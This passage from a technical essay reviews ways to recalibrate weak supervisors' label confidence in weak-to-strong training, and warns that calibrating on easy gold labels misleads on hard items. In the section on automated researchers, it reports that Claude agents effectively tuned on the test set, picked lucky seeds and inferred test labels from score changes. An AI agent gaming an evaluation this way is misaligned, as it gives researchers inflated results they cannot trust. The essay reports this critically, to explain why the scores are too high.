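Moving a label from 0.05 to 0.40 takes an extreme temperature of about 7. The temperature of 2.12 from the earlier example of an overconfident supervisor moves it only to 0.20. The target then starts to favour the student's answer slightly earlier, after 15% of training instead of 19%.

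Once α reaches 0.5, the target favours the student's answer for any weak label other than exactly 0 or 1, but the label still determines how strongly. A student that matches a target of 0.525 is barely on the "yes" side, so training on other items could easily change its hard answer to "no", which would lower the target to 0.025. A corrected label of 0.40 gives a target of 0.70, which makes that change less likely. Keeping the student's answer helps if it was right and hurts if it was wrong, so recalibration is most useful with students that are usually right when they disagree with their supervisors.

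Burns and colleagues also tried multiplying the supervisor's and student's probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. On a yes/no task this adds the two logits, as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule. Recalibration can change these targets a lot. If the student's probability is 0.80, a weak label of 0.05 gives a target of 0.17, while a corrected label of 0.40 gives 0.73. But training repeats the calculation with the student's updated probability, so it counts the supervisor's evidence again each time. Any label below 0.5 keeps lowering the student's probability, and recalibration only slows the decline. In preliminary tests, multiplying the probabilities beat plain training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss.

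EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested the main confidence loss on open models, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervising the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. If it were equally likely to do better or worse on each dataset, the probability of a result at least this good would be about 0.013. Tests that also consider the size of the differences gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which suggests that it did much worse on some of the other five datasets. Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect with models of roughly this size.

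The team tried two other losses, one that penalised uncertainty in the student's predictions and one that trained only on items the student was still unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy. Recalibration would affect the second loss, because its cut-off for "unsure" was the median confidence of the weak labels. Softer labels would lower the cut-off and exclude more items.

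Relabelling the pool with the trained student and starting again didn't consistently help either. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out most of what the student knows about these tasks, which would leave little for recalibration to add. But the team measured performance with AUC, so the results don't show whether any of the changes gave the student a better threshold between "yes" and "no".

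### Weighting labels by how consistent the supervisor is

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, measured confidence without gold labels. They asked the supervisor each question several times, reordering the answer options or paraphrasing the question, and looked at how often its answers agreed. They then either filtered the data, keeping the half of the questions with the most consistent answers, or reweighted it, keeping every question but giving more weight to answers that came up often.

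They tested both methods with four pairs of models on commonsense questions (HellaSwag), exam questions (MMLU), moral judgements (ETHICS) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Because the reworded questions also enlarge the training set, they included versions with the same amount of data as plain training. The average changes in student accuracy compared with plain training, in percentage points, were:

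| Method | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, same amount of data | +1.4 | +0.8 | +14.6 | +0.6 |
| Filtering, all reworded questions | +3.6 | +1.2 | +14.3 | +0.7 |
| Reweighting, same amount of data | −0.3 | +2.9 | +7.1 | +0.6 |
| Reweighting, all reworded questions | +3.0 | +2.5 | +13.6 | +1.3 |

With equal amounts of data, filtering raised accuracy in 14 of 16 cases and reweighting in 13. The large gains on ETHICS came where plain training had left students well below their supervisor. Three students scored only 60.5% to 73.4% after plain training, while their supervisor scored 79.0%. Filtering raised them to between 80.4% and 81.6%, so most of the gain came from catching up to about the supervisor's level.

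On HellaSwag, the extra data accounts for more than half of filtering's gain and apparently all of reweighting's. The equal-data comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence either, because only the new methods trained on reworded questions. A random sample of reworded questions would have been a better baseline. The models were also close in size, and one supervisor was more accurate than its student's strong ceiling on two datasets.

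Reweighting makes labels more extreme, whereas an overconfident supervisor's labels usually need to be less extreme. Suppose a supervisor answers "yes" to four of five versions of a question. Guo and Yang's formula gives each "yes" a weight of 0.95 and the "no" a weight of 0.05. If the student treats the five versions as the same question, together they act like a soft label of 0.99, with about three quarters of the weight of a unanimous answer. The formula has its own temperature, which was set to 0.2 without using gold labels. A few hundred gold labels could show whether answers with four votes out of five are right 99% of the time.

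*Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* (2022) tests weighting a teacher's labels by the uncertainty of each prediction, using a labelled validation set of 500 images. The teacher, an image classifier trained on 12,500 labelled photographs, was only 56% accurate on CIFAR-100. Weighted training beat ordinary distillation at almost every temperature, and the best student combined weighting with a temperature of 2, so softening the labels and weighting them seem to help in different ways. But the student was a smaller network than its teacher, and the temperature was a training setting, not fitted for calibration.

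### Combining several supervisors

A group of supervisors provides another way to estimate confidence, since an answer on which they all agree is more likely to be right. Cui and colleagues combined five small models, which were 68.5% to 73.1% accurate on yes/no science questions, to train a student with a strong ceiling of 89.8%. They compared three methods:

| Method | Student accuracy without the confidence loss | With the confidence loss |
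|---|---|---|
| Average the training losses from the five supervisors | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| FlyingSquid | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Bayesian method | 83.1% | 86.6% |

FlyingSquid is the method closest to recalibration. It estimates each supervisor's accuracy from how often the supervisors agree with each other, without gold labels, and combines their five answers into one soft label. It did no better than simple averaging here.

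The Bayesian method leaves the supervisors' labels as they are and changes what the student predicts. The student outputs a distribution over possible probabilities rather than a single probability, and this distribution should be wide when the evidence is poor. The method added nothing by itself but helped when combined with the confidence loss, which gives the student's own answers some weight. A second dataset, on commonsense reading comprehension, showed the same pattern with three supervisors. Without the confidence loss, the Bayesian student scored 69.4% and FlyingSquid scored 69.9%. With the confidence loss, the Bayesian student scored 76.0% and FlyingSquid scored 70.6%.

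Confidence appeared to matter more when the student had to write text, in an experiment where the models extracted details such as times and names from spoken requests. Training on the supervisors' words as hard labels gave a PGR of −0.15. Using the supervisors' probabilities for those words raised it to 0.45, and also spreading the remaining probability over other words raised it to 0.67. This is direct evidence that a strong student can benefit from a weak supervisor's confidence, even without recalibration. But the probabilities for the other words came from the student, so the last step also added the student's own knowledge. The results are also noisy, with standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.31 over three runs.

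The same task shows a possible use for calibration maps. Cui and colleagues tried three ways to weight the supervisors. Equal weights gave a PGR of 0.59, and fixed weights based on each supervisor's performance gave 0.67. Weighting each supervisor by its confidence in its own answer gave only 0.24. They suggest that the word-level probabilities already contained the confidence information. The supervisors' confidences may also not have been comparable. If one model's 0.9 means 90% accuracy and another's means 65%, weighting by raw confidence gives the second model too much weight. A separate map for each supervisor, fitted on the same gold items, would put their confidences on a common scale.

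Even accurate confidences wouldn't always give the best weights for the student. Li and Cai built two situations that look identical without gold labels. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation, and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

### Corrected labels from automated researchers

The highest scores for methods that use weak confidence come from Anthropic's team of Claude agents, described in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Besides the agents' best method, the paper describes one that corrects the weak labels, which reached a PGR of 0.78 on preferences between chatbot replies, and one that orders the labels by confidence, which reached 0.68. The human researchers reached 0.23.

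The method that scored 0.78 works like this:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which reply is better. Use three different prompts, each with the replies in both orders, and turn the results into a starting probability.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor prefers the first reply when it really is better, and how often it does so when it isn't. Let both rates vary with the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's preference, the stability of that preference across prompts, and whether the two models agree.
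3. Combine the starting probability with the supervisor's answer using Bayes' rule.
4. Adjust the sharpness of the result, making confident labels sharper and uncertain ones softer.
5. Train the student on these labels, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

Suppose the strong model gives the first reply a 30% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers it. If the supervisor prefers the first reply in 70% of cases where it is better and 40% where it isn't, the new label is

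(0.3 × 0.7)/(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.43.

The label still favours the second reply. The label would be 0.79 with a better supervisor whose rates were 90% and 10%. If the two rates were equal, the supervisor's answer would carry no information and the label would stay at 0.30.

Step 2 estimates the supervisor's reliability, much as a calibration map does, but without gold labels. Gold labels could improve those estimates. However, the supervisor's confidence is only one of four inputs to this step, and the method also uses the strong model's knowledge and repeated training. Wen and colleagues don't report results with these components removed one at a time, so we can't attribute the 0.78 to better confidence.

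The production test suggests that the strong model's knowledge was essential. When Wen and colleagues applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4, it gained 0.5 points, within the noise. They blame the first step, where the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. They had asked it only to choose immediately between the two replies, and suspect that letting it reason first might work better.

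The method that scored 0.68 uses the supervisor's confidence more simply. The student trains for two passes on the half of the labels the supervisor is more confident in, then three passes on all of them at half the learning rate. Unlike a confidence cut-off, this keeps the harder items in training. Temperature scaling would change the soft labels but not which pairs come first. The human researchers also tuned a method that trains on confident labels alone, so the second phase may explain much of the improvement.

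A third method, which scored 0.62, softened labels selectively. It first replaced the weak labels with predictions from strong students that hadn't trained on those items. It then measured how much the student's loss on each item fell during training. For the 40% of items whose loss fell least, it moved the labels towards 0.5, with larger changes where the loss fell less. This resembles the finding in ordinary distillation that softening helps when it is concentrated on doubtful items. But the first step had already changed the labels themselves, so here too the effect of confidence is unclear.

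All these scores are probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they effectively tuned their methods on the test set. Some agents also picked lucky random seeds or worked out individual test labels from changes in the score. The human researchers had only a week to tune their methods, while the agents had about 800 hours of combined working time. Wen and colleagues also tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on coding, where it depended on the strong model's poor initial answers.

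### Using a calibrated weak model after training

A weak model can also be used to correct a strong model's confidence without training the strong model. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by looking for contradictions between the two models. In its example, a strong model gives half the items a probability of 0.10 and the other half 0.70, an average of 0.40. A weaker model gives every item 0.50 and is known to be calibrated. The true share of positives must then be 50%, so the strong model's probabilities are too low on average. The smallest correction, in terms of squared error, raises them to 0.20 and 0.80. This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 no matter which half of the items is positive.

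One study used pretrained language models to correct the overconfidence of their more accurate chat versions. In tests on three families of 8-billion-parameter models, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy stayed about the same, with occasional slight gains.

A recalibrated weak supervisor could also help check the confidence of a student that has already been trained. Recalibrating on gold labels would make the supervisor's probabilities trustworthy, and comparing the two models on a large unlabelled pool would show where the student's probabilities contradict the supervisor's. This would probably improve the student's calibration rather than its accuracy.

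### Spending the gold labels on early stopping

Gold labels may improve accuracy more if they are used to decide when to stop training. Burns and colleagues found that large students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to copy the supervisor's errors, sometimes within a single pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at the best point according to the true test labels raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 over stopping according to the weak labels. With the confidence loss, the advantage over stopping on weak labels was only about 5 points. In reward modelling, stopping on true labels raised PGR by about 5 points over training to the end.

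These figures are upper limits, because Burns and colleagues chose the stopping point on the same labels they used to measure accuracy. Choosing it on a small gold set would also be less reliable. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 accuracy points, 10 points of PGR are worth 2 points of accuracy. Suppose that on 6% of items, one of two saved versions of the student is right and the other is wrong. With 300 gold labels, the measured difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the better version will usually, but not always, score higher. With about 600 labels, a 2-point difference would equal two standard errors.

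## When does calibrating on easy gold labels mislead?

A calibration map fitted on gold items works on the pool only if those items resemble the pool, but gold labels tend to cover its easier part. Weak supervisors are used mainly for questions that people can't answer with certainty, and people can't provide gold labels for those questions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* points out that even experts may struggle to label data in fields such as cosmology and biology. Labels are also more plentiful for easier, well-studied problems. For example, Uzunoğlu and colleagues wanted to improve students on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, but used gold labels from MATH, an easier collection, because labelled training data for AIME is scarce.

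### A correction that makes the labels worse

Write s for the supervisor's confidence in its answer. A map fitted on easy gold items learns

P(correct | s, easy),

while the pool needs

P(correct | s) = P(easy | s) × P(correct | s, easy) + P(hard | s) × P(correct | s, hard).

Calibrating on easy gold labels can make a supervisor's confidence less accurate than leaving it alone. Suppose 70% of the pool items to which a supervisor gives a confidence of 0.90 are hard, and it is right on 60% of the hard items and 95% of the easy ones. Its true accuracy on these items is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705, so the raw confidence is 19.5 points too high. A map fitted on easy gold items raises the confidence to 0.95, which is 24.5 points too high.

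The remaining error is the share of hard items times the difference in accuracy, 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245. The number of gold labels doesn't appear in this formula, because more easy labels only give a more precise estimate of 0.95. Testing the map on held-out gold items doesn't expose the problem either, if those items are also easy:

| Label for these items | Log loss on easy gold items | Log loss on the pool |
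|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (raw) | 0.215 | 0.754 |
| 0.95 (fitted on easy items) | 0.199 | 0.920 |
| 0.705 (true rate in the pool) | 0.393 | 0.607 |

On the easy gold items, the harmful correction looks like an improvement, and the right one looks like a serious mistake.

The damage depends on how the student uses the labels. Hard labels cut at 0.5 stay the same. Soft labels train the student slightly more strongly towards the supervisor's answer, whether or not it is right. The damage is worst when only labels above a confidence cut-off are kept. With a cut-off of 0.95, none of the raw labels would have passed, but all the recalibrated ones do. Their confidence implies an error rate of 5%, while the actual rate is 29.5%.

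Easy gold labels can still help a supervisor that is overconfident even on easy items. If the raw confidence in this example were 0.99, the same map would lower it to 0.95 and cut the error from 28.5 points to 24.5. As long as the supervisor is less accurate on hard items than on easy ones with the same score, a correction that lowers confidence moves the label towards the true rate without overshooting it. A correction that raises confidence moves the label away from the true rate unless the raw score was also too low for the pool. Applying only the corrections that lower confidence is therefore a sensible precaution. For temperature scaling, this means rejecting any T below 1, a restriction that Mattei and Loureiro suggested for a different reason.

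### Right on average, wrong on easy and hard items

Gold items drawn at random from the pool would give these items a label of 0.705, which is correct on average. But that label is 24.5 points too low for the easy items and 10.5 points too high for the hard ones. The ECE is still zero because the two errors cancel when weighted by the number of items. A strong student can probably tell many of the hard items from the easy ones, and it then learns the wrong rate for both, as in the earlier example of algebra and geometry questions.

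Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in 1977, after asking people general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of each answer. People were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets.

The hard-easy effect can occur without a psychological cause. The simplest explanation, from Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. Even the perfectly calibrated label of 0.705 shows the effect. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) worked out the mathematical conditions for the effect and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases.

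The choice of difficulty measure can also create the effect artificially. If "easy" means that the supervisor got the item right, its accuracy is 100% on easy items and 0% on hard ones, so any supervisor will look underconfident on easy items and overconfident on hard ones. The measure has to come from another source, such as human ratings, other models' results or features of the problem itself.

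### How closely does a language model's confidence follow difficulty?

Michael and colleagues built a test whose difficulty comes from the problem itself. A model is given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability. Averaged over 11 models, confidence on the one-year questions was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. On the 20-year questions, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. From the one-year to the 20-year questions, the actual probability rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46.

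The effect was much weaker in models that reason before answering. For every 10 points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 1.7 points in the five reasoning models and 7.3 points in the six chat models. All eleven models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a weak supervisor is by definition a less capable model, so the chat models are probably the better guide to its behavior.

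On two of the easier ordinary question sets, about science and reading comprehension, every model except the smallest was underconfident. Calibrating on gold labels from sets like these would raise confidence, which is the dangerous direction. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, is also the most like a typical weak supervisor, so an easy gold set may at least move confidence in the right direction for very small supervisors.

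*Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares 12 models on standard and hard tasks. Predictions of success based on the models' effort ratings matched accuracy on the standard tasks on average, though not for every model. On the hard tasks, the predictions were 13 points too high. Predicted success minus accuracy rose for all 12 models from the standard to the hard tasks, by 3 to 24 points. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that three models' confidence responded even less to difficulty than people's does.

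*Alvorada-Bench* (2025) reports more encouraging results. On Brazilian university entrance exams, models were more than 90% accurate when they reported low uncertainty, and they reported more uncertainty on questions they considered hard. Their reported uncertainty is therefore useful for ranking labels, but these results don't rule out the hard-easy effect, because a model can be well calibrated over a whole exam while making opposite errors on its easy and hard questions.

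### Moving a map from easy items to hard ones

The classic evidence that calibration decays comes from image classifiers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, fitted temperatures on clean images and then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They ran a similar test on online advertising data (Criteo) by corrupting the inputs. They also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the ECE for the median distorted dataset, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distorted datasets exceeded:

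| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7%, 28.8% | 4.9%, 18.0% | 3.7%, 11.0% |
| ImageNet | 10.2%, 16.4% | 7.2%, 12.9% | 3.2%, 5.3% |
| Criteo | 9.7%, 13.5% | 11.3%, 14.9% | 10.0%, 14.1% |

On images, temperature scaling still helped, but ECE after scaling rose steeply as the distortion grew stronger. On the advertising data, temperature scaling did worse than no correction. Distortion makes images harder to classify, but it isn't quite the same as difficulty. Li and colleagues note a similar problem in image segmentation, where temperatures fitted in one domain often transfer poorly to another.

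With language models, it matters whether a calibration map is fitted on easy problems and applied to hard ones, or the reverse. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) fitted such maps, using Platt scaling and isotonic regression, on sets of mathematics problems of different difficulty. Maps fitted on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, improved calibration on GSMHard, a version with larger numbers, but maps fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse.

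This is good news for anyone with an easy gold set, but it probably depends on the raw scores. Token probabilities are often close to 1, which is too high even for easy problems, so calibrating on an easy gold set lowers them. In the worked example, a raw confidence of 0.99 is 39 points too high on hard items, and the easy map cuts the error to 35 points. The hard map would lower the confidence on easy items from 0.99 to 0.60, increasing the error from 4 points to 35. Ma and colleagues advise calibrating on data of the same difficulty as the data on which the map will be used.

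A confidence cut-off chosen on easy items can let through far more errors than intended on hard ones. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, choose cut-offs meant to keep the error rate of the accepted answers below 10%. When they set the cut-off on easy questions and used it on hard ones, the error rate was 23.3%. They used another model's results to define difficulty.

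### Learning on easier problems which labels to trust

Uzunoğlu and colleagues come closest to testing easy gold labels in weak-to-strong training itself. Their trust predictor is the small network described earlier, which judges weak labels from the supervisor's internal activations. For three Qwen3 supervisors, they trained the predictor on MATH's training problems, calibrated it on MATH's test problems, and applied it to Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, with no further training. For a Gemma 3 supervisor, they made a smaller jump, from GSM8K to MATH. (One table in the paper names different datasets for Gemma, but the description of the experiment gives these.) Purity is the share of correct labels among those the predictor ranked highest:

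| Gold data → pool | Supervisor | AUC | ECE | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH → Omni-MATH | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 69% |
| MATH → Omni-MATH | Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.08 | 68% |
| MATH → Omni-MATH | Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.10 | 73% |
| GSM8K → MATH | Gemma 3 1B | 0.84 | 0.14 | 95% |
| Chess → chess | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.91 | 0.02 | 95% |

The predictor still ranked labels well on harder mathematics problems, but its probabilities were off by 8 to 14 points on average. In chess, where the gold items and the pool came from the same source, the error was only 2 points. Mathematics may be harder to calibrate than chess even without a change in difficulty. Without the expected calibration error on new problems from the original source, it's unclear how much of the error the extra difficulty caused.

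Confidence scores can be miscalibrated on hard labels and still rank them well. If difficulty lowers the log-odds of every hard label by the same amount, for example, every probability is wrong but the order among the hard labels stays the same. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar difference between ranking and calibration on unfamiliar mathematics problems, for a model trained to state calibrated confidence. A predictor that read the model's activations ranked the model's answers better than the stated confidence did after isotonic correction (AUC 0.93 against 0.87), but its calibration error was slightly higher (ECE 0.14 against 0.13).

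The results on general-knowledge questions are even better but less trustworthy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the predictor on MMLU and applied it to five other question sets. With the Qwen3 supervisor, the AUC averaged 0.92, compared with 0.82 for predictors trained and tested on the same set. They attribute this to MMLU's much larger training set, which has about 100,000 questions. But those include questions from other collections, among them ARC and OpenBookQA, which supply three of the five test sets. The AUC on those three was at least 0.996, probably because the predictor had been trained on the same questions and answers. On SciQ and Social IQa, the other two sets, it was 0.85 and 0.76.

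For mathematics, they then trained students by reinforcement learning on the selected labels. The Qwen3 students took AIME problems and the Llama student took MATH problems. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Supervisor → student | Random labels | Supervisor's confidence | Trust predictor | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B → 4B | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
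| Qwen3 4B → 8B | 27.2 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 8B → 8B | 26.8 | 27.3 | 27.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B → Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |

Selecting labels with the trust predictor beat selecting them by the supervisor's confidence in every comparison. The Qwen3 students gained 0.1 to 1.3 points, and these gains were not tested for significance, because the tests compare the predictor with gold labels. The Llama student gained nearly 10 points. Training it on random or confidence-selected labels had left it below the 45.8% it scored before training.

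On general knowledge, the predictor did better than the supervisor's confidence for all eight students, by 0.7 to 5.8 points, though the overlapping questions probably inflated the gains. In chess, where there was no jump in difficulty, it did better for seven of eight students, with changes from −1.5 to +6.6 points.

For the smallest Qwen3 supervisor, the labels that the predictor selected from Omni-MATH break down by difficulty as follows:

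| Difficulty rating | Share of pool | Share of selected labels | Selected labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 12% | 57% | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 12% | 25% | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 8% | 5% | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 35% | 9% | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 32% | 3% | 21% |

This closely resembles the worked example. Two thirds of the pool is in the two hardest bands, where only 10 of the 51 selected labels were right, though all 51 passed the same cut-off as the easy ones. The larger Qwen3 supervisors did better, with 42% to 45% right in the hardest bands and 83% to 85% in the easiest. The predictor largely avoided the problem by selecting few hard items, and part of its high AUC may come simply from recognising easy problems.

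Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used gold labels from the pool in one step of their experiments. To decide how many labels to keep, they first counted how many of the supervisor's answers were right. Someone with only easy gold labels could copy the ranking but wouldn't know how many labels to keep. The alternative that Uzunoğlu and colleagues offer, the cut-off with a safety margin described earlier, also needs labelled items from the pool.

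A larger jump in difficulty might damage even the ranking. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) trained language models at one of ten difficulty levels and tested them at others, using six benchmarks. Performance fell significantly as the gap between the levels widened. Those models learned to answer questions rather than judge labels, but a trust predictor may well have the same weakness.

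### Drawing gold items at random from the pool

The most reliable remedy is to draw the gold items at random and label whatever comes up, however hard it is. The difficulty is that experts may skip the items they can't settle, which makes the gold set easy again. Suppose the random draw contains 400 items at a confidence of 0.90, with the same mix as before. The experts settle all the easy items and the more tractable half of the hard ones:

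| Items | Number | Supervisor right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 120 | 114 |
| Hard, settled | 140 | 105 |
| Hard, unsettled | 140 | 63 (unknown to the experts) |

Dropping the unsettled items gives an accuracy of 219/260, or 84%, when the true figure is 70.5%. Counting them gives a range, from 55% if the supervisor got all of them wrong to 90% if it got all of them right. The range is wide, but it is enough to reject the map that raises confidence in these labels to 0.95, so it's worth recording which items the experts gave up on.

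### Making difficulty an input to the map

With some gold labels for hard items, the map can treat easy and hard items differently. The simplest version adds one term to Platt scaling:

q = σ(az + b + cd),

where d is 1 for hard items and 0 for easy ones. In the worked example, a = 1, b = 0.75 and c = −2.54 turn a confidence of 0.90 into 0.95 on easy items and 0.60 on hard ones. All the gold items help to fit the slope, so this takes fewer labels than two separate maps. A more elaborate version, *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022), predicts a separate temperature for each item. Multicalibration, with levels of difficulty as the groups, has the same aim.

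The map needs a difficulty measure for every pool item. Asking the model to rate difficulty is easy but unreliable. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, models recognised the hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring to a problem hurt performance most on problems the models rated easy. A map that relied on their ratings would leave confidence high on those same problems. Ratings from people or results from other models are safer, if they cover the whole pool.

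Salem and colleagues set separate cut-offs for groups defined by topic and difficulty. If they can't bound a group's error rate, or an answer misses the group's cut-off, they use the cut-off for a broader group. The model declines to answer only if the answer meets none of the cut-offs. On a set of school science questions, two of their three models stayed within the 10% error budget in all 500 resampled trials. When the researchers removed difficulty from the grouping, the models exceeded the budget in about 11% of trials. However, grouping by difficulty reduced the share of questions the models answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of these two models answered no questions and the other still exceeded the budget.

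Such refusals are hard to avoid with few gold labels. Even if the supervisor makes no mistakes on a group's gold items, we need 22 items to be 90% sure that its error rate on that group is below 10%, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. To be 90% sure about five groups at once, we need 38 items in each.

### Reweighting the easy gold labels

If the gold set contains some hard items but too few, one can give them more weight when fitting the map. Each gold item's weight is its group's share of the pool divided by its group's share of the gold set. Suppose 190 of 200 gold items are easy and 10 are hard, while 70% of the pool is hard. Then each easy item gets a weight of 0.3/0.95 = 0.32, and each hard item gets a weight of 0.7/0.05 = 14.

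This weighting removes the bias, but the result depends mostly on ten labels. In the worked example, the estimated rate of 0.705 would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 20, so the 200 labels give about as much precision as 20 drawn at random from the pool.

If the gold set has no hard items, reweighting cannot make up for their absence, but the software's output may not show the problem. The weights commonly come from a classifier trained to tell gold items from pool items, which will usually assign a finite weight to every gold item. The hardest of the easy items are then treated as if they represented the hard ones, and the calibration map looks normal. Counting the gold items at each level of difficulty before fitting shows whether hard items are missing.

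### Shrinking confidence where there are no gold labels

Without gold labels for hard items, one can only guess how accurate the supervisor is on them, but some guesses are safer than others. Suppose the easy map gives hard items 0.95, and someone lowers this to 0.75 as a precaution. The extra log loss per item, compared with a label equal to the true rate, would be:

| True accuracy on hard items | Label of 0.95 | Label of 0.75 |
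|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.556 | 0.054 |
| 90% | 0.021 | 0.072 |

Shrinking the supervisor's confidence unnecessarily makes the labels worse by about 0.05, while failing to shrink it when needed makes them worse by about 0.50. Shrinking is therefore the safer choice for label quality. It may not be better for the student, because softer labels have less influence on training. The student would then learn less from the supervisor on hard items, which helps if its own knowledge of them is better than the supervisor's and hurts if it isn't.

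Shrinking the supervisor's confidence toward 0.5 also can't correct the labels for answers that are wrong more often than right. If a trap in the question misleads the supervisor most of the time, even a label of 0.5 for the supervisor's answer is too high.

Ensembles offer a less arbitrary way to decide how much to shrink the supervisor's confidence. When separately trained supervisors disagree about an item, averaging their probabilities lowers the confidence without any gold labels. This may be why ensembles held up better than temperature scaling on distorted images. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit, and training that many is practical when the supervisor is small. But averaging does not correct confident mistakes that the supervisors share, and on the advertising data the ensemble was no better calibrated than an uncorrected single network.

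### Reporting calibration by difficulty

All of these problems can be present even when the overall ECE is low. A more useful report would divide the pool into bands of difficulty and give each band's share of the pool, number of gold labels, average confidence and accuracy. If 70% of the pool lies in bands with no gold labels, the accuracy for those bands should be left blank, so that readers don't mistake a low ECE on the other 30% for a result on the whole pool.

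The student's accuracy also needs a breakdown by difficulty, because harm on hard items will not show up on a test set of mostly easy ones. Even when the test set isn't skewed toward easy items, average accuracy can hide a lack of progress on hard ones, as it did when Burns and colleagues trained students only on easy chess puzzles.
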